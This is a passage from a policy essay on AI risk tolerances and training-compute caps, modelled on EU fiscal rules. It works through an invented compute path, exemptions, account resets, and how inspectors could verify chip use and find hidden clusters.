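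Parry and colleagues' survey shows how this could work. Respondents imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. If 50% of those with AI succeeded, it was 1.3%. A regulator willing to accept a risk of 0.7% could set the capability threshold at a 25% success rate. Inspectors would then only need to count the novices who succeeded, which is much harder to dispute than a probability of catastrophe.

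The threshold would still depend on a few opinions about a trial that has not taken place. It could also become outdated if more people tried to build weapons or if defences improved. Koessler and colleagues therefore also use risk estimates directly, as a second check. If an estimate exceeded the risk limit, the company might have to inform its board or the regulator, or run more thorough tests, even if the model had passed its capability tests. A government could enforce those duties because it can check whether the company made an estimate, who made it and whether the company reported it.

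### Outside assessors, cautious figures and the burden of proof

Independent assessors would remove much of the incentive to underestimate risk. Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. One might estimate how likely attackers are to obtain a pathogen, and another how likely they are to release it. Nobody could then easily steer the total towards a desired result.

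There is a little evidence that outside review works. Murray and colleagues planted three false probabilities among the twelve that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. But this was one expert in a field with plenty of data, and he might have missed a small shift within the plausible range. Independent assessors can also honestly disagree, as the 200-fold gap between forecasters shows. Outside review also takes a lot of expert time, up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

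Regulators could also compare the limit with the highest plausible estimate instead of the best guess. In the power-grid example that estimate is 5%, so the model would fail under a 1% limit. The developer would then have a reason to gather evidence as well as to make the model safer. If the evidence showed that the second and third steps each had at most a 20% chance of success, the highest total would fall to 0.8% and the model would pass. But the highest estimate still leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare, extreme events account for much of the harm.

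Finally, the law could make the developer prove that its model is safe, so that missing evidence counts against the developer. OpenAI already does this in some cases, by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it cannot rule that out. A regulator could go further and publish a default value for every step, which would apply unless the developer had good evidence for a different one. EU governments similarly have to justify any departure from the Commission's assumptions.

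The strictness of such a rule would depend largely on what regulators accept as proof that a model meets it. No developer could show today that its model has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, so a limit copied from aviation would ban every advanced model. If regulators instead accepted any plausible argument, the limit would stop very few models.

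## Could an AI limit be set by risk but enforced on compute?

Under the EU's fiscal rules, the Commission tests whether a country's debt is likely to fall, converts the result into a spending path, and then checks only the spending. An AI regulator could similarly decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate how much training compute keeps models below that level, and enforce only the compute limit. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

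### Triggers, caps and paths

Existing laws and most proposals use compute in one of two simpler ways, as a trigger for other duties or as a fixed cap.

| | Trigger | Fixed cap | Risk-based path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the number | Size of the most advanced models | Judgement | A risk tolerance and an estimate of the compute that would exceed it |
| Effect above it | Tests and other duties | Ban | Ban |
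| Change over time | Up or down | Down, or when negotiators agree | Down every year, with revisions at fixed dates |

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws use triggers, and Heim and Koessler defend that approach. They would also let regulators require precautionary safeguards for every model above the threshold, if developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects triggers to develop into official approval before large training runs, and companies that refuse oversight to lose access to the most advanced chips. The forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposal for an international treaty with a trigger. With any trigger, someone still has to decide after the tests whether the model is safe enough.

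MIRI's draft treaty sets a fixed compute cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because a number leaves less room for dispute than a description. But they did not calculate their number from a risk estimate. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls it a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with existing methods. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. That is a reasonable argument for a low cap, but without a stated risk tolerance, later negotiators would struggle to agree on what evidence would justify raising or lowering it.

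No published proposal appears to combine a risk tolerance, a compute path calculated from it and revisions at fixed dates. Several contain some of these parts:

- Koessler and colleagues start from a risk tolerance but use it to set capability thresholds. They point out that US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures a plant needs.
- *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has thresholds that fall over time, but to keep up with better algorithms rather than to meet a stated level of risk.
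- The stepped limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed would rest mainly on perplexity, not compute.
- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to grow more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. His five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists, include risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

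### An invented compute path

The following illustrative path uses invented risk figures. Governments decide that a new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Experts then estimate how much training compute it would take, with current methods, to produce a model that reaches this limit. Their middle estimate is 10^27 FLOP, but they think there is a 10% chance that the true level is below 10^26.

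The governments want to be 90% sure, so they set the starting cap at 10^26. If they accepted the 70% that the Commission uses for debt, the cap would be about 4 × 10^26, assuming the experts' uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The governments expect algorithmic efficiency to triple every year, so the cap falls by two thirds a year:

cap in year *n* = 10^26 ÷ 3^(n − 1)

Each developer has an account. If a developer exceeds its cap by 20%, the regulator divides the developer's cap for the next year by 1.2. Using less than the cap earns no credit, because a weak model this year does not make a strong one safer next year. Every two years, the governments repeat the whole calculation.

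The invented lab from earlier has 20,000 chips, which together perform about 7 × 10^23 operations a day. In the first year, it trains a model for 130 days and stays 10% below the cap.

In the second year, the cap allows 48 days. The lab finishes pretraining on time, but reinforcement learning takes longer than planned, so the run lasts 58 days. That summer, researchers discover a training method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer brought a gain of that size, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In the autumn, the lab uses the new method to train another model and stops exactly at the cap.

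| | Year 1 | Year 2, spring | Year 2, autumn | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's cap (FLOP) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Compute used (FLOP) | 9.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Efficiency compared with year 1 | 1 | 3 | 21.6 | 65 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 |

The governments want to keep effective compute at or below 10^26. The spring run, which exceeds that level by 20%, breaks the rule, but the autumn run obeys it despite exceeding the level sevenfold. By the experts' original estimates, the autumn model has about a 43% chance of exceeding the risk tolerance, instead of the 10% that the governments accepted.

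At the end of the second year, the governments revise the path. The old path would have allowed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the third year, and they divide this by 7.2 to get 1.5 × 10^24. The lab's earlier overrun lowers its own cap to 1.3 × 10^24, which its chips would reach in less than two days of training, compared with almost five months in the first year. The lab can still use its chips to run existing models, but it would probably lobby hard against such a sudden cut.

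### When the estimates go out of date

Keeping an estimate fixed for several years is much riskier for AI than for a country's potential growth, because one discovery can multiply what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either country objected to a tighter cap, the looser one would return. Keeping the tighter cap until both agreed to lift it would be safer, though governments might be less willing to sign a treaty with that rule.

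Their draft also contains a better protection against surprises. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Under the invented path, the list would have stopped the autumn run until the regulator had examined the new method and adjusted the cap. But inspectors would have to read developers' training code, and the compute limit would become partly a control on research.

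Regulators cannot rely on the cap to prevent such discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many would still have been possible under various caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Whitfill and colleagues expect a compute shortage to slow it.

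A frozen estimate can also make the cap too strict, so a revision should raise it if tests show that models at the cap are harmless.

### Exemptions for safety research and defence

The EU exempted defence spending from its paths and, about a year later, extended the exemption to energy. An AI limit would face similar requests for exemptions. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe, though the United States or China could veto them. The exceptions could cover training runs above the cap.

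In the EU, the exemption has a ceiling of 1.5% of GDP a year, so officials can calculate the most it will add to a country's deficit. An exemption for AI training is more dangerous because a single run could produce the model that the cap was supposed to prevent. The regulator could reduce this risk by exempting only tests of existing models. But a more capable model has to be trained before researchers can study its safety, so a general exemption for "safety research" would cover some of the riskiest training.

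Public accounts of compute use would make it easier to notice if developers relabelled their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If the share for safety research jumped just as a cap tightened, the evaluators could ask why. For this to work across the industry, developers would have to be required to report their figures using common definitions.

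Defence would be the hardest exemption to contain. Barnett warns that governments may have many AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. An exemption would leave rival countries unable to inspect some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

An escape clause modelled on the EU's would make this worse. The EU's clause requires exceptional circumstances outside a country's control, and a rival's military AI programme would easily qualify. Portugal does not have to borrow to buy weapons because Estonia does, but if China or the United States left its compute path for military reasons, the other would have a strong reason to follow. A safer clause would cover a single training run, approved in advance for a stated purpose and carried out in a facility that both countries can inspect.

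### Restarting the account

When a new EU government submits a new plan, the count of past overspending can start again. An AI developer could try something similar by moving its models to a new company. It could also train a model up to the cap and then start another run from that model. If the cap applied to each run separately, ten such runs could use ten times the capped amount of compute.

The draft treaty's separate limit on further training of finished models partly deals with this. A risk-based path would need an account that follows the model, including its copies and later versions, whoever owns them. Without one, resets would do more harm than in the EU, where past overspending worsens the budget balance from which the next path starts, because no similar figure would carry a developer's past overruns into its next cap.

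### Compliance while risk rises

Belgium keeps to its spending path while its debt rises, and the invented lab's autumn run has a more serious version of the same problem. Risk could also rise because users let models reason for longer or because more people attempt attacks, and a compute account would show none of this.

Everyone can see from Belgium's debt that compliance has not been enough, and can argue for a stricter path. There is no such figure for AI risk, so a compute path could fail for years without anyone noticing.

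The EU kept its 3% deficit limit alongside the spending paths, and an AI regulator could keep capability tests alongside the compute cap. Models well below the cap would still need testing, and a bad result would stop their release. Scher and colleagues propose a version of this, in which their technical body could pause a monitored run if the model showed worrying capabilities. Developers would again dispute what the tests mean, but low training compute would no longer be enough to make a harmful model legal.

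### Debt can be repaid

The EU can make up for overspending with a larger adjustment later. In the invented path, the lab's lower cap in the third year punishes the compute overrun but does not remove the model that the extra compute produced.

Deleting the model would not fully solve the problem either, because other countries could not verify that every copy was gone. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of leading open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive. He adds that the point of no return is unclear, so governments may learn only afterwards that they have passed it.

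An AI limit therefore has to work before and during training. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. With inspectors present, the invented lab would have had to stop on day 48 of its spring run, and the account would be needed mainly for measurement errors.

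AI also changes too fast for a four-year plan. Even if efficiency only triples every year, a fixed amount of compute becomes 81 times as effective over those four years.

Even yearly revisions could be too slow if governments negotiated them at the EU's pace. The Council set Italy's path about seven months after the Commission sent Italy its first reference trajectory. In seven months, efficiency would nearly double if it tripled every year, and nearly quadruple if it grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Governments would have to set each cap for the methods they expect to be in use when it takes effect, which adds another forecast.

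### What inspectors would have to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides verification into three tasks: stopping declared chips from being used for banned training, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

For declared chips, researchers have proposed many overlapping checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups them into six layers, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some that rely on people. The checks include measuring electricity use, monitoring network traffic, repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the results match, and protecting whistleblowers. Belfield describes sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared run. Some of these methods still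 need development, but inspectors can always have the power cut as a fallback.

New chips are also fairly easy to track for now because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need.

Hidden chips are the weak point, and a falling cap makes them harder to find. At 40% of full speed, a developer that trains for 90 days would need this many H100-class chips to reach each cap in the invented path:

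| | Cap (FLOP) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| Year 2 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| Year 3 on the original path | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| Year 3 after the revision | 1.5 × 10^24 | 500 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. By the third year of the invented path, satellites would no longer be enough to find a violation.

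This assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. If 1% of those, about 10,000 chips, were in one place, they could reach the revised third-year cap in less than five days.

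These figures may be too pessimistic, because intelligence agencies can probably find more than researchers can with public data. However, developers may learn to split a large training run among many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to make this harder. MIRI concedes that its own limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters probably cannot be monitored reliably.

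Rival governments would also have to let each other's inspectors in. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under nuclear arms treaties despite deep distrust. Governments may be less willing to open data centres that also do military or commercial work.

If every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Governments would therefore do best to start registering chips while the cap is still high, years before they need to find a cluster of 500.
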